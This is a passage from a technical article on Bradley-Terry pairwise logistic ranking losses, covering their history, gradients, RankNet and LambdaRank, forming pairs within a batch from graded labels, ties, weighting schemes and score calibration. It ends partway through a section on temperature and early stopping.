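# Bradley-Terry ranking losses for fitting predicted scores to observed orderings

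## The Bradley-Terry model and its logistic loss

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that gives each item a single number for its strength and uses two items' strengths to compute the probability that one ranks above the other. The items may be chess players, wines, search results, exam essays or proteins. Statisticians mostly use the model to find the strengths that best fit observed results, such as who beat whom or which wine a taster preferred. In machine learning, a trained model, often a neural network, computes an item's strength from a description of the item. Training uses observed orderings as data and reduces the pairwise logistic loss, also called the Bradley-Terry loss.

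The loss suits data in which the order is more reliable than the numbers. For example, a teacher who marks three answers incorrect, partly correct and correct ranks them without claiming that the two steps are equally large. These marks are ordinal labels, and any two answers with different labels form a comparison with a known result. Because the loss uses only the order, a model can rank every answer correctly and still produce scores that can't be read as grades or probabilities.

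### Strengths and scores

Let item A have strength a and item B strength b, both positive. The model states that

P(A above B) = a / (a + b)

If a is 3 and b is 1, A ranks above B with probability 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1. Most modern work uses the logarithms of the strengths, because these can take any value, positive or negative. With s_A = ln a and s_B = ln b, the same formula becomes

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))) = σ(s_A − s_B)

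where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In the example the scores are 1.10 and 0, their difference is 1.10, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75. From here on, "score" means this logarithmic number.

Giving each item a single score restricts the model strongly. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model determines them all from 99 free numbers (one of the hundred scores is redundant, as explained below). It also makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with observing the converse, that this multiplication rule implies the Bradley-Terry model. Because of the rule, the model cannot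 represent rock-paper-scissors cycles. The usual fitting method also assumes that the outcomes of different comparisons are independent given the scores.

### Origins in chess and taste testing

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess. Tournament organisers ranked players by games won, which works when everyone plays everyone equally often. In *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English version 2001), Zermelo pointed out that this "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", where some players have played more games than others. He instead looked for the player strengths that made the observed results most probable. The original paper dates from 1929, or 1928 in some citations. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts that Zermelo tried the method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924, and that the subject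 then received little attention for about 25 years.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, which they did not cite. Bradley was interested in food evaluation at the time, and in September 1952 he presented *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation* to a symposium of biometricians and horticulturalists. A taster can usually say which of two samples is better but would struggle to score either one. Glickman notes that the chess ratings Arpad Elo introduced in the early 1960s use the same formula.

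In a slightly older model from 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone also derived the probability of a preference from the difference between two numbers, but used the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Both curves may be wrong for a given dataset. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns the curve from the data, alternating between updating the scores and fitting the rising curve that best matches the results. Most machine-learning work uses the sigmoid, whose loss and gradient are simple to compute.

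### From likelihood to loss

Take a record of comparisons, and in each one call the item that came out on top the winner. For a given set of scores, the model assigns each result the probability σ(g), where g is the score gap: the winner's score minus the loser's. If the results are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these terms. Zermelo's method, now called maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each comparison then contributes

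loss = −ln σ(g) = ln(1 + exp(−g))

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each comparison is a row of data with +1 in the column of one item, −1 in the column of the other and zeros elsewhere. The regression has no intercept, and its coefficients are the scores. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes how public leaderboards of language models use this method. Every vote between two models' responses is one row, and the fitted coefficients rank the models.

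Four values show how the loss behaves. The slope in the last column is the change in loss per unit of extra gap.

| Score gap | Probability given to the observed order | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |

The slope equals −σ(−g), which is minus the probability that the model gave to the wrong order. Misordered pairs therefore have the most influence on the next update. A pair with a gap of −1 has about six times the influence of a pair with a gap of 2. When the scores are equal, the loss is ln 2 and the slope is −1/2, so training still pushes the two items apart. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, likens this property to a built-in margin. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the loss to molecular models,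 derives the same weighting, and adds that the loss is strictly convex in the gap, so the slope always flattens as the gap grows.

The gradients on the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose the scores can move freely, the gap is −1 and the step size is 0.1. The winner's score rises by 0.073, the loser's falls by 0.073, and the gap shrinks to about −0.85. However badly a pair is misordered, the slope never falls below −1, because the loss approaches a straight line as the gap becomes more negative. This limits the influence of a mislabelled pair, which under a squared error would grow with the size of the mistake.

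As the winner's score rises above the loser's, the slope of the loss approaches zero without reaching it. An item that wins every comparison therefore has no finite best score, because a higher score always lowers the loss a little further. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Lester Ford's 1957 proof that finite and unique best scores exist only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Chess results often meet this condition because strong players sometimes lose. Orderings taken from a single set of labels cannot meet it, since no answer marked incorrect ever outranks one marked correct. If each answer had its own free score, the gaps between correct and incorrect answers would grow for as long as training ran. In practice, early stopping, a penalty on large values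 or the limits of the scoring model keep the gaps finite, and their size then depends partly on those choices.

### Adding a constant to every score

Only differences enter the loss. If every score rises by the same constant c, then

(s_A + c) − (s_B + c) = s_A − s_B

and each probability, loss and gradient with respect to the scores stays as it was. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 fit any set of comparisons exactly as well as 100, 101 and 103. In terms of strengths, the shift multiplies every strength by the same factor. Statisticians settle the matter by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero, which is why a hundred items have only 99 free numbers. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, call the property translation invariance and show that several other popular ranking losses share it.

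Doubling the scores preserves their order but turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scored item wins from 73 to 88 per cent. The loss on a correctly ordered pair falls from 0.313 to 0.127, and the loss on a pair misordered by the same amount rises from 1.313 to 2.127. Comparisons with mixed results therefore give information about the scale of the scores but none about their zero point.

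If every pair comes from within a group, such as answers to the same question, adding a different constant to each group's scores doesn't change the loss. A score of 2 for an answer to one question therefore need not indicate the same quality as a score of 2 for an answer to another.

### RankNet and the scoring of unseen items

If each player's strength is a separate free parameter, the model cannot score a player who has not yet played. Computing strength from measured properties solves this problem. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an early version by A. Springall, in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its variables. Fitting the model to the comparisons determines the weights, which can then be used to score any new item measured on the same variables.

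RankNet, a system for ordering web search results, put a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a function f that maps the features of one document, given a query, to one score. For a pair in which the first document should rank higher, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(f(x₁) − f(x₂))))

The same network processes both documents, and only the loss combines the two outputs. After training, the network scores documents one at a time, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Running a model on every pair of documents would have been far too slow for a search engine.

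The data covered 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each, described by 569 features. People had rated some of the documents from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). The 384,314 training documents yielded about 3.5 million pairs, each made of two documents returned for the same query. Burges and colleagues measured the outcome with NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. A two-layer network reached 0.488 on the test queries and a linear version 0.477. The best rival method, RankProp, reached 0.460. All three scores are low partly because only about 1 per cent of the test documents had a rating.

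The most informative comparison is with linear PRank, which scored 0.412. PRank also computes a weighted sum of the features, but it must learn the thresholds that separate one rating from the next as well. Burges and colleagues had argued that learning these thresholds makes ranking unnecessarily hard. The result is consistent with that argument, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Outside search, the lack of thresholds is a drawback because RankNet cannot determine which rating a document should get.

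The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so updating the network after every pair can be slow. Burges later described a way to update it only once per query. Each pair pushes its two documents' scores by equal and opposite amounts, so one can add up all the pushes on each document before updating the network. This cut training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents to nearly linear.

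Microsoft used RankNet in its web search. According to the company's retrospective, *RankNet*, the model trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while the previous system had needed several days on a cluster. Its main weakness, according to the retrospective, is that the loss counts a misordered pair far down the list as heavily as one at the top, where users look. Its successor, LambdaRank, multiplied each pair's gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two documents would cause. Reward models, which score a language model's responses to a prompt, use the RankNet construction with responses in place of documents.

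### Order agreement, pair calibration and scale calibration

Papers on ranking losses use the word "calibration" for more than one property, and neither property is the same as getting the order right.

*Order agreement* is the share of item pairs that the scores put in the same order as the labels. In one RankNet test on artificial data, the network misordered 10 per cent of the test pairs, so its order agreement was 90 per cent.

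*Pair calibration* means that a model's predicted probabilities for the order of two items match how often those orders occur. For example, among all pairs to which the model gives a 70 per cent chance of a certain order, that order should occur 70 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines pair calibration formally as one of a family of conditions on predicted rankings.

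*Scale calibration* means that each item's score, read as a grade or a probability, matches the observed grades or frequencies. Yan and colleagues require that some monotonic function of the score equal the item's expected label. This requirement is meaningful in practice only if the function is fixed in advance, for instance by reading the score directly as a grade. Otherwise, a suitable function could cancel any constant error.

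Suppose a teacher gives three essays the grades 1, 2 and 4 out of 5, and a model gives them the scores 5.2, 6.0 and 8.1. The model orders all three pairs correctly, but its scores are useless as grades because they are all above the top of the scale. Subtracting 4.1 from each would give 1.1, 1.9 and 4.0, which are close to the teacher's grades. The subtraction doesn't change the pairwise loss, so the 4.1 has to come from the grades themselves.

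Three essays are too few to judge whether the pairwise probabilities are calibrated. The two weaker essays' scores differ by 0.8, which the model converts into a 69 per cent chance that the higher-scored essay is the better one. Checking that figure requires many pairs with a gap near 0.8. If the higher-scored essay wins in 95 of 100 such pairs, the ordering is excellent but the probabilities are much too low. Doubling every score would raise the predicted chance to 83 per cent without changing the order of any pair.

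Training on pairs does not guarantee calibrated pair probabilities, even though the loss is computed from them. Thies and colleagues tested several ranking methods on two real datasets, one about films and one about politics. The method with the best pair calibration trained a separate classifier for every pair of items, without assigning each item a single score. When they converted the same classifiers' outputs into one Bradley-Terry strength per item, calibration became poor.

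## Forming pairs in a batch from ordinal labels

Ordinal labels grade items individually, so the training program has to build comparisons from them before it can apply the pairwise logistic loss. It usually does this within a batch, the group of items that a model processes between two updates of its weights. The pair set consists of all pairs in the batch whose labels differ.

### The procedure

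1. The model gives every item in the batch a score.
2. The program goes through all pairs of items and keeps those whose labels differ, with the higher-labelled item first. Each pair enters once.
3. For each pair it subtracts the second score from the first and applies the loss to this score gap.
4. It averages the losses over the pairs it kept, and the update lowers that average.
5. If all the labels are the same, it skips the batch.

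With y for labels, s for scores and P for the pair set, the batch loss is

L = (1/|P|) Σ ln(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over all (i, j) with y_i > y_j

Without step 5, a batch whose labels are all identical would cause a division of zero by zero. Most software records the result as "not a number", and a single update with that value can ruin every weight in the model. The labels are known in advance, so the program can check them before computing any scores.

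Only the first step runs the model, so a batch of 64 items needs 64 model runs even though it contains 2,016 pairs. The remaining steps are arithmetic on single numbers. In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), Burges, Ragno and Le found that processing each document once, instead of once for every pair it belonged to, made RankNet training on web search data 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer one.

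Forming pairs from ordinal labels goes back at least to 1999, when Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, looked for a loss suited to labels with no known distances between them. Squared error requires those distances, and ordinary classification error ignores the order, so it penalizes calling a correct answer incorrect no more than calling it partly correct. They instead counted inversions, pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, and left out pairs with equal labels. They proved that a model's inversion count is proportional to the error rate of a classifier that takes two items and predicts which ranks higher. The constant of proportionality depends on the numbers of items and pairs but not on the model, so any method for training classifiers can be applied to ordinal labels.

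Herbrich and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the pairs, penalising any pair in which the higher-level item did not outscore the other by at least 1. In a simulation with five levels and only 5 to 45 training items, it learned the order much faster than a classifier that treated the levels as unrelated categories. Regression on the level numbers did about as well, which they attributed to how they had set its thresholds and error tolerance. RankNet also used pairs but replaced the margin penalty with the logistic loss.

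### A worked batch

For example, a batch might contain four answers to one question. Answer A has label 2 (correct) and score 1.4. Answers B and C both have label 1 (partly correct), with scores 1.1 and 0.6. Answer D has label 0 (incorrect) and score 0.9. Four answers form six pairs, but B and C have the same label, which leaves five ordered pairs.

| Pair, higher label first | Score gap | Loss | Push on each item |
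|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| B, D | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| C, D | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

The losses add up to 2.852, and their mean is 0.570. The last column gives the size of the slope, σ(−g), which raises the first item's score and lowers the second's by the same amount. C and D are in the wrong order, so their pair has the largest loss and the largest push. Adding up the pushes on each answer and dividing by the five pairs gives the net effect:

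| Answer | Label | Score | Pushes up | Pushes down | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.4 | 1.113 | 0 | +0.223 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 0.450 | 0.426 | +0.005 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.574 | 0.310 | +0.053 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.402 | −0.280 |

B hardly moves because A pushes it down about as hard as D pushes it up. A rises even though it already has the highest score, because a correctly ordered pair still has some loss. Apart from rounding, the net pushes sum to zero, so the average score does not change. If the scores could move independently, one step of size 1 would take them to 1.62, 1.10, 0.65 and 0.62, putting C just above D and lowering the mean loss to 0.452. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same weights, so changing one answer's score also shifts the others.

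### Ties

The procedure above drops the tie between B and C because an ordinal label, as Herbrich and colleagues describe it, is a coarse measurement of a continuous quantity. Two answers marked partly correct are therefore unlikely to be equally good, and forcing their scores together would teach the model an equality that the marker never claimed. Without the tie, the model can rank them by what it has learned from other comparisons.

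The alternative is to pull tied scores together. RankNet's general loss accepts any target probability, and a target of 1/2 expresses a tie. For a gap g between tied items the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−g)) + g/2

which is lowest when the scores are equal. B and C have a gap of 0.5, so their tie adds a loss of 0.724 and a push of 0.122 that lowers B and raises C. That is enough to make B fall instead of rise. The mean loss over six pairs is now 0.596. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because even a perfectly fitted tie costs ln 2, or 0.693. Mean losses with and without ties are therefore not comparable.

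Burges and colleagues trained with and without tied pairs on artificial data with six levels. With the largest training set, the 101,858 pairs without ties gave an order agreement of 69.0 per cent, and all 122,500 pairs gave 68.8 per cent. On three smaller sets the results differed by no more than 0.1 points. They concluded that ties make little difference, at least for data of this kind. However, the main benefit of tied pairs is that they pull the scores of equally labelled items together, and order agreement does not measure this. The benefit matters when scores must later fall into separate bands, one for each grade. *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) goes further and penalizes tied essays by the full difference between their scores.

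When someone compares two items directly and calls them equal, that tie carries more information than a tie between coarse marks, which is mostly an artefact of the scale. Dropping these direct judgements therefore discards evidence. *Support vector comparison machines* (2014), which is about learning from such judgements, points out that the plain Bradley-Terry model cannot represent them and that Davidson extended the model to ties in 1970.

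Laboratory measurements cause the opposite problem because they are continuous and almost never tie. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) applies the loss to every pair of protein sequences whose measured values differ. This includes nearly every pair, even those whose difference is smaller than the measurement error. Requiring a minimum difference would remove the least reliable orderings but add another setting to choose.

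### Weighting the pairs

Weighting all pairs equally follows from the likelihood if every comparison is a separate observation, and it needs no further assumptions about the labels. However, ranking an incorrect item above a correct one then gets the same weight as ranking a partly correct item above a correct one.

Weighting each pair by its label gap corrects this. In the worked batch, only A and D are two levels apart, so their loss counts twice and the weighted mean becomes 0.554. Items with widely separated labels usually have a large score gap early in training, so their gradient shrinks while neighbouring levels are still poorly separated. The extra weight helps these pairs keep contributing. But a weight of 2 assumes that two steps on the scale are worth twice one step, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish. The next section covers the probability model that such weights imply.

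Search engines need weights that favour the top of the list. If a query has 100 documents, two of them relevant, and a model ranks those two first and last, 98 pairs are misordered. Moving the relevant documents to second and third leaves only two misordered pairs but puts an irrelevant document first. Burges, Ragno and Le used a version of this example with a list of any length to introduce LambdaRank.

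LambdaRank, as mentioned earlier, multiplies each pair's push by the change in NDCG that a swap would cause. It sorts the items by their current scores before each update. If items i and j then have labels l and ranks r, the multiplier is

|ΔNDCG| = |2^(l_i) − 2^(l_j)| × |1/log(1 + r_i) − 1/log(1 + r_j)| / N

where N is the best total the list could reach. The multiplier is large when the labels are far apart and one of the items is near the top. *ScoreStop* (2026), which studies when to stop training such models, uses the same bookkeeping as the table of net pushes above: it adds the weighted contributions from pairs in which an item should rank higher and subtracts those in which it should rank lower.

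In the worked batch, the scores rank the answers A, B, D, C. The next table shows how each scheme divides the total push among the five pairs, in rounded percentages.

| Pair | Equal weights | Label gap | LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20 | 17 | 24 |
| A, C | 15 | 12 | 26 |
| A, D | 18 | 30 | 43 |
| B, D | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| C, D (misordered) | 27 | 23 | 3 |

The one misordered pair receives 27 per cent of the push under equal weights but only 3 per cent under LambdaRank, because it sits at the bottom of the list. C moves down, since A pushes it down harder than D pushes it up. D falls faster than C, so the error shrinks, but slowly. This weighting makes sense for a search engine but suits grading poorly, where the line between incorrect and partly correct matters as much as the line above it.

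Burges reports that LambdaRank also works when the multiplier uses the change in another measure of list quality instead of NDCG. *LambdaRankIC* (2026), written for financial prediction, uses a rank correlation, which covers the whole order. Swapping two items changes Spearman's correlation in proportion to their distance in the predicted ranking times their distance in the true one, wherever they are in the list.

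LambdaRank specifies gradients directly instead of deriving them from a loss, and their multipliers jump whenever two items swap ranks. Burges therefore tests whether training has reached a maximum of NDCG by shifting the trained weights slightly in random directions and recording whether NDCG falls each time. If it falls in all of 459 directions, there is 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of directions would increase NDCG.

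### Averaging over batches and rubric dimensions

Brookes and colleagues sum the losses over the pair set, while most of the other systems in this section take the mean. Summing gives every pair the same influence on training, but the size of an update varies with the mix of labels in the batch. Taking the mean keeps update sizes comparable across batches, but the only valid pair in one batch counts as much as 21 pairs combined in another.

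The same trade-off arises when graders mark each answer on several rubric dimensions, such as content and style. Suppose a batch of eight answers has 21 valid pairs for content but only 7 for style, because seven of the answers have the same style mark. Pooling all 28 pairs gives content three quarters of the weight. Averaging within each dimension and then across dimensions gives each dimension half the weight, so each style pair counts three times as much as a content pair. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for grading open-ended answers, averages in this way and leaves out any dimension without a valid pair in the batch. This suits a rubric whose dimensions matter equally, but it gives more influence to dimensions where every valid pair includes one of a few answers, and so to any marking errors in those answers.

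### Pairs within one question or across questions

RankNet compares only documents returned for the same query, because labels often aren't comparable across queries. Burges notes that the same web page can have different labels for different queries. Exam marks have a similar problem, since a 3 on a hard question may reflect better work than a 4 on an easy one. If a batch pairs answers to different questions, differences in question difficulty and marker strictness enter the loss as if they were differences in quality. A model can then lower its loss by recognising which question an answer belongs to.

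Pairing only within questions avoids this, but each question's scores can then shift by a different constant without changing the loss. The training data would therefore give no basis for using a single pass mark across all questions. Cross-question pairs tie the scores to a common zero point, as long as the rubric gives each level the same meaning for every question. The section on reward models covers the evidence on such pairs.

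Whether to pair only answers to the same question also affects how to fill a batch. Eight answers to four questions, two for each, form 28 pairs, but only four pair answers to the same question. If the program draws answers at random from thousands of questions, most batches will contain no such pair. To get these pairs, the program has to load several answers to each question together.

### Batch size and skewed labels

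The number of valid pairs is the sum, over all levels, of the number of items at that level times the number of items at lower levels. A batch with labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs for level 1 and 3 × 5 = 15 for level 2, so 21 of its 28 possible pairs are valid. This is the maximum for eight items on three levels.

Skewed labels sharply reduce the number of pairs with different labels. If 90 per cent of items share a level, a random batch of eight has a probability of 0.9⁸, about 43 per cent, of containing only that level and therefore no such pairs. The table assumes two levels in a ratio of 9 to 1.

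| Batch size | All pairs | Valid pairs on average | Chance of no valid pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.1 | 66% |
| 8 | 28 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 16 | 120 | 21.6 | 19% |
| 32 | 496 | 89.3 | 3.4% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 362.9 | 0.1% |

When memory is short, programs often process several small batches and add up their gradients before updating the weights. This amounts to using one large batch for a pointwise loss, which compares each prediction with its own label, but not for a pairwise loss, because no pair spans two small batches. Demiroglu, Unal and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP*, train a scorer of medical scans with batches of four and add up the gradients of two. Each update therefore uses at most 12 pairs, compared with 28 for a single batch of eight. One remedy is to score all the items first, compute the gradient for each score from all the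 pairs, and then backpropagate through the model in small batches. Separating the steps in this way also made RankNet training faster.

A batch can yield many valid pairs but few that include the rare grades. *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023) lists the grades in Web30K, a public dataset of search results: 51.4 per cent of documents have grade 0, 32.5 per cent grade 1, 13.4 per cent grade 2, 1.9 per cent grade 3 and 0.8 per cent grade 4. Two documents drawn at random have different grades 61 per cent of the time. But about 55 per cent of those pairs match grade 0 with grade 1, and four out of five random batches of eight documents contain nothing above grade 2. Training on such batches would seldom compare a good result with an excellent one.

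Sampling a fixed number of items from each level addresses both problems, because every batch then includes every level and has valid pairs. Herbrich and colleagues similarly made sure that each training set contained at least one example of every rank. With two levels in a ratio of 9 to 1, a batch of four items from each level yields 16 valid pairs, compared with an average of 5 for random batches of the same size.

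In ordinary classification, this kind of sampling distorts the predicted probabilities, because the model learns a false frequency for the rare class. A pairwise loss on two levels avoids this. Every valid pair contains one item from each level, so the sampling changes the odds of both possible orders by the same factor, which cancels. With three or more levels, sampling changes which comparisons dominate, much as weights would. In the balanced batches just described, each rare item also appears nine times as often as each common one, so the model may memorise it.

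### Dependence between pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but the amount of information does not. Eight items labelled on a three-level scale form at most 21 pairs with different labels. Twenty-one independent yes-or-no results could take more than two million combinations, but the eight labels can take only 6,561, because most comparisons follow from others. If A has a higher label than B, and B a higher one than C, then comparing A with C adds no information. The model's probabilities are linked too, because the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Burges and colleagues proved that the probabilities of neighbouring pairs determine all the others, so with eight items in a row, seven probabilities determine all 28.

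A single wrong label affects every pair that includes the mislabelled answer. Suppose that in a batch labelled 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, a marker enters one of the 2s as a 0. Its three comparisons with the 1s are reversed, two false comparisons with the remaining 2s appear, and two true comparisons with the 0s are lost, so seven of the 28 pairs are wrong. These errors all push the same answer's score down, whereas seven independent errors would tend to cancel out in training.

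The standard error of an average over all pairs usually shrinks with the square root of the number of items, not the number of pairs. Going from 100 items to 400 multiplies the pairs by about sixteen but only halves the standard error. A confidence interval that treats every pair as an independent observation will therefore be far too narrow. Resampling whole items, or whole questions if answers to the same question resemble one another, gives a more accurate interval.

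*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. People ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI first shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response could appear in eight comparisons and so contribute to eight separate updates. This had much the same effect as going through the data several times, which quickly worsened the model's results on new data.

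To address overfitting in their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues kept all the comparisons from one prompt together in the same update. The model then processed each response once, so nine responses took nine runs instead of 36. They also divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons, which stopped prompts with nine responses from outweighing prompts with four. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, excluding ties. They report that the model no longer overfitted and that its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly.

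Forming pairs inside the batch gives graded answers the same protection, because each answer contributes to one update per pass however many pairs it joins. Writing all the pairs to a file and shuffling them brings back the original problem. If someone later splits that file at random into training and test pairs, the same answer can also appear in both sets, and the test will overstate how well the model ranks unseen answers. The split must therefore come before the pairing, by answer or, preferably, by question. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets.

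## Setting the scale of the scores during training

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it does not determine their zero point. When every item has one fixed label, it usually does not determine their spread either. Working out which scores give a low loss when the pairs come from labels shows what a training method has to add.

### The best scores for two levels

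Suppose a mark is either correct (1) or incorrect (0), and markers sometimes disagree about the same answer. Answer A gets a 1 with probability p and answer B with probability q. If the two marks are independent, A ranks above B with probability p(1 − q), and B above A with probability q(1 − p). In all other cases the marks tie and the pair drops out of the loss. Among the pairs that remain, the odds that A ranks first are

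p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

The average loss is lowest when σ(s_A − s_B) equals A's share of wins among these pairs. The best score gap is therefore the difference between the two answers' log-odds, and the best score for any item with probability p is

s = ln(p/(1 − p)) + c

where c is an unknown constant, the same for all items.

For example, suppose eight of ten markers mark A correct and five of ten mark B correct. Pairing every mark for A with every mark for B gives 100 pairs, of which A wins 40, B wins 10 and 50 tie. Excluding ties, the odds are 4 to 1 in A's favour, so the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 have this gap, and the sigmoid turns them into the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5. Scores of 3.39 and 2 fit the pairs equally well, but the sigmoid turns them into 0.97 and 0.88. When marks have only two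 levels, adding the right constant to well-fitted pairwise scores is therefore enough for the sigmoid to give usable probabilities.

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) gives a different optimum, in which σ(s_A − s_B) equals the plain probability that A has the higher label. In the example that would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. This formula holds only if ties never occur, because the loss ignores tied pairs.

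With two levels, any strictly increasing function of p gives the best possible ranking, as Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) explain in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*. The log-odds are one such function, and using the logistic loss narrows the choice to them.

### More than two levels

With three or more levels, the argument needs a model of how labels arise. A convenient one, which statisticians call an adjacent-categories model, makes the chance of level m proportional to

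exp(a_m + m·s)

where s is the item's score. The constants a_m are the same for all items and make some levels more common than others. Raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds of each level against the level below by e, about 2.7. With two levels the model reduces to the log-odds formula above.

Now suppose one of two items has label m and the other a lower label n. The odds that A is the one with label m are

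exp(a_m + m·s_A + a_n + n·s_B) / exp(a_n + n·s_A + a_m + m·s_B) = exp((m − n)(s_A − s_B))

The constants cancel, so the log-odds of the observed order equal k·g, where k is the difference between the two labels and g is the difference between the two predicted scores. The corresponding loss is ln(1 + exp(−k·g)).

This gives label-gap weights a probability model, but it puts the weight inside the exponential, giving ln(1 + exp(−kg)). The previous section multiplied the whole loss by the weight instead, giving k·ln(1 + exp(−g)). When the scores are equal, the gradient in both versions is twice as large for a two-level pair as for a one-level pair. At a score gap of 2, the gradient for a two-level pair has a magnitude of 0.238 with the weight outside but only 0.036 with it inside, because the inside version already gives the observed order a probability of 98 per cent.

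The position of the weight also changes the fitted scale. In an example with three levels and equal constants, two items have true scores of 0 and 1. The first item gets each label a third of the time, and the second gets labels 0, 1 and 2 in 9, 24 and 67 per cent of cases. Over many pairs of labels, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the fitted scores is 1.00 with the weight inside, 1.31 with no weight and 1.47 with the weight outside. All three versions rank the items correctly, but only the first recovers the true gap. This advantage depends on the score affecting every step of the scale equally. The section on reward models covers losses that instead learn thresholds for graded preferences.

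### Why scores can spread without limit

These optima are finite because the same item can receive different labels. Most datasets contain only one label per item, so freely adjustable scores have no finite optimum, as the first section explained.

If an item gets label 1 every time it appears, its observed log-odds are infinite, so in a sense infinite scores are correct. Menon and colleagues point out the same difficulty in ordinary logistic regression, where scores must go to infinity as the true probability approaches 0 or 1.

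The spread of the scores grows slowly. If two free scores start out equal and the step size is 0.1, the gap between them is about 2.9 after 100 steps, 5.3 after 1,000 and 7.6 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the gap. The order is correct after the first step, and later steps only raise the model's confidence, which reaches 99.95 per cent at a gap of 7.6. A falling training loss is therefore not evidence that the ranking is still improving.

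Sharing parameters between items can keep the scores from spreading apart without limit if the model is simple enough. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the loss is that of a logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. The best weights are finite if every set of weights misorders at least one pair, because scaling up the weights eventually raises the loss on that pair by more than it lowers it on the others. A large neural network can usually order all its training pairs correctly, so sharing parameters doesn't limit its scores in the same way.

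Noisy labels limit the score gaps only when the model cannot memorise them. The ten markers' verdicts on A and B lead to a finite gap because the same text appears with both labels. If ten nearly identical answers appear once each with conflicting marks, a small model has to give them similar scores, so the conflict again limits the gaps. A large network may distinguish the answers by some detail, fit every mark and keep pushing the scores apart.

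Yan and colleagues describe a separate problem, which is that the average score can drift. When scores can move independently, the updates cancel out and the average stays the same. In a neural network, an update that widens one gap also moves other scores, and the loss doesn't correct any shift that all of them share. On Istella, a public dataset of search results, the average score moved by tens during 100,000 training steps with the RankNet loss. With the softmax loss, which compares each relevant item with the whole list, it moved by thousands. Such drift eventually erases small differences between scores, because floating-point numbers are spaced further apart as they get larger. In the 16-bit format that many training programs use, neighbouring numbers near 10,000 are 8 apart, so a gap of 1 can't be represented.

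### Temperature, penalties and early stopping

Dividing the score gap g by a temperature τ gives the loss ln(1 + exp(−g/τ)). If the scores are unbounded, a model can cancel the temperature by multiplying its scores by τ. The temperature then changes the units of the scores and the speed of training, but it doesn't create a finite optimum.

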